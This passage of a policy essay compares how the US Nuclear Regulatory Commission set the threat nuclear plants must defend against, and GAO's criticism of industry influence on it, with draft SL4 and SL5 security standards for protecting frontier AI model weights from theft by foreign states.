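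Other parts of the recommendation changed after the nuclear industry saw it. The industry objected to including certain weapons, and the NRC's staff later removed some of them. NRC officials said the reason was further analysis of the intelligence. GAO didn't show that this was false, but it criticised the process for creating the appearance that the industry's view of what it could reasonably defend against had shaped the recommendation. The staff who assessed the threat had also been collecting the industry's comments on it.

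The commissioners, who made the final decision, had no explicit criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against. GAO recommended that they develop such criteria and that a different office handle the industry's comments.

The NRC tried to use one description for both what attackers could do and how much of that the owners should pay to stop. People can easily mistake what owners must defend against for all that attackers could do. Suppose the analysts expect 12 attackers and the owners can afford to defend against eight. If the official threat is eight attackers, guards may think they are prepared for the likely attack. If the regulator records both numbers, the government knows that it has to deal with the other four.

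The same problem could arise with AI. Companies that would have to pay for SL5 helped to write the draft standard, and their knowledge of how AI research works is essential to it. GAO's criticism applies less to the draft because its definition of the attacker comes from RAND's earlier report and doesn't change when a measure turns out to be expensive. But a company that finds SL5 too costly can still decide that fewer of its models need it, or certify a building that an outsider would have rejected.

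The nuclear rule on enemy states would also be a poor model for AI companies. An armed attack by a foreign government on an American power plant would be an act of war and is very unlikely, but foreign governments try to steal American technology all the time. A rule that excluded them would leave out the attackers that matter most for frontier models, and companies would prepare mainly for criminals.

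Companies and the government could still usefully divide the work. A company might have to stop ordinary state hacking operations by itself, while the government helped with top-priority ones. Soldiers can reach a nuclear plant during an attack, but nobody can retrieve weights after a theft. The government would therefore have to provide most of its help in advance, for example by vetting staff, supplying better encryption devices and warning companies about foreign operations.

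The NRC also stages a mock attack on each plant at least once every three years to see whether the guards can stop it. This tests whether the plant can defend against the official threat, but not whether the NRC has chosen the right threat. AI companies have no equivalent requirement, and the intelligence agencies best able to play the attacker would have to agree to take part. Until they do, a company's claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 will be based mostly on the defenses it has built rather than on how well they held up in such a test.
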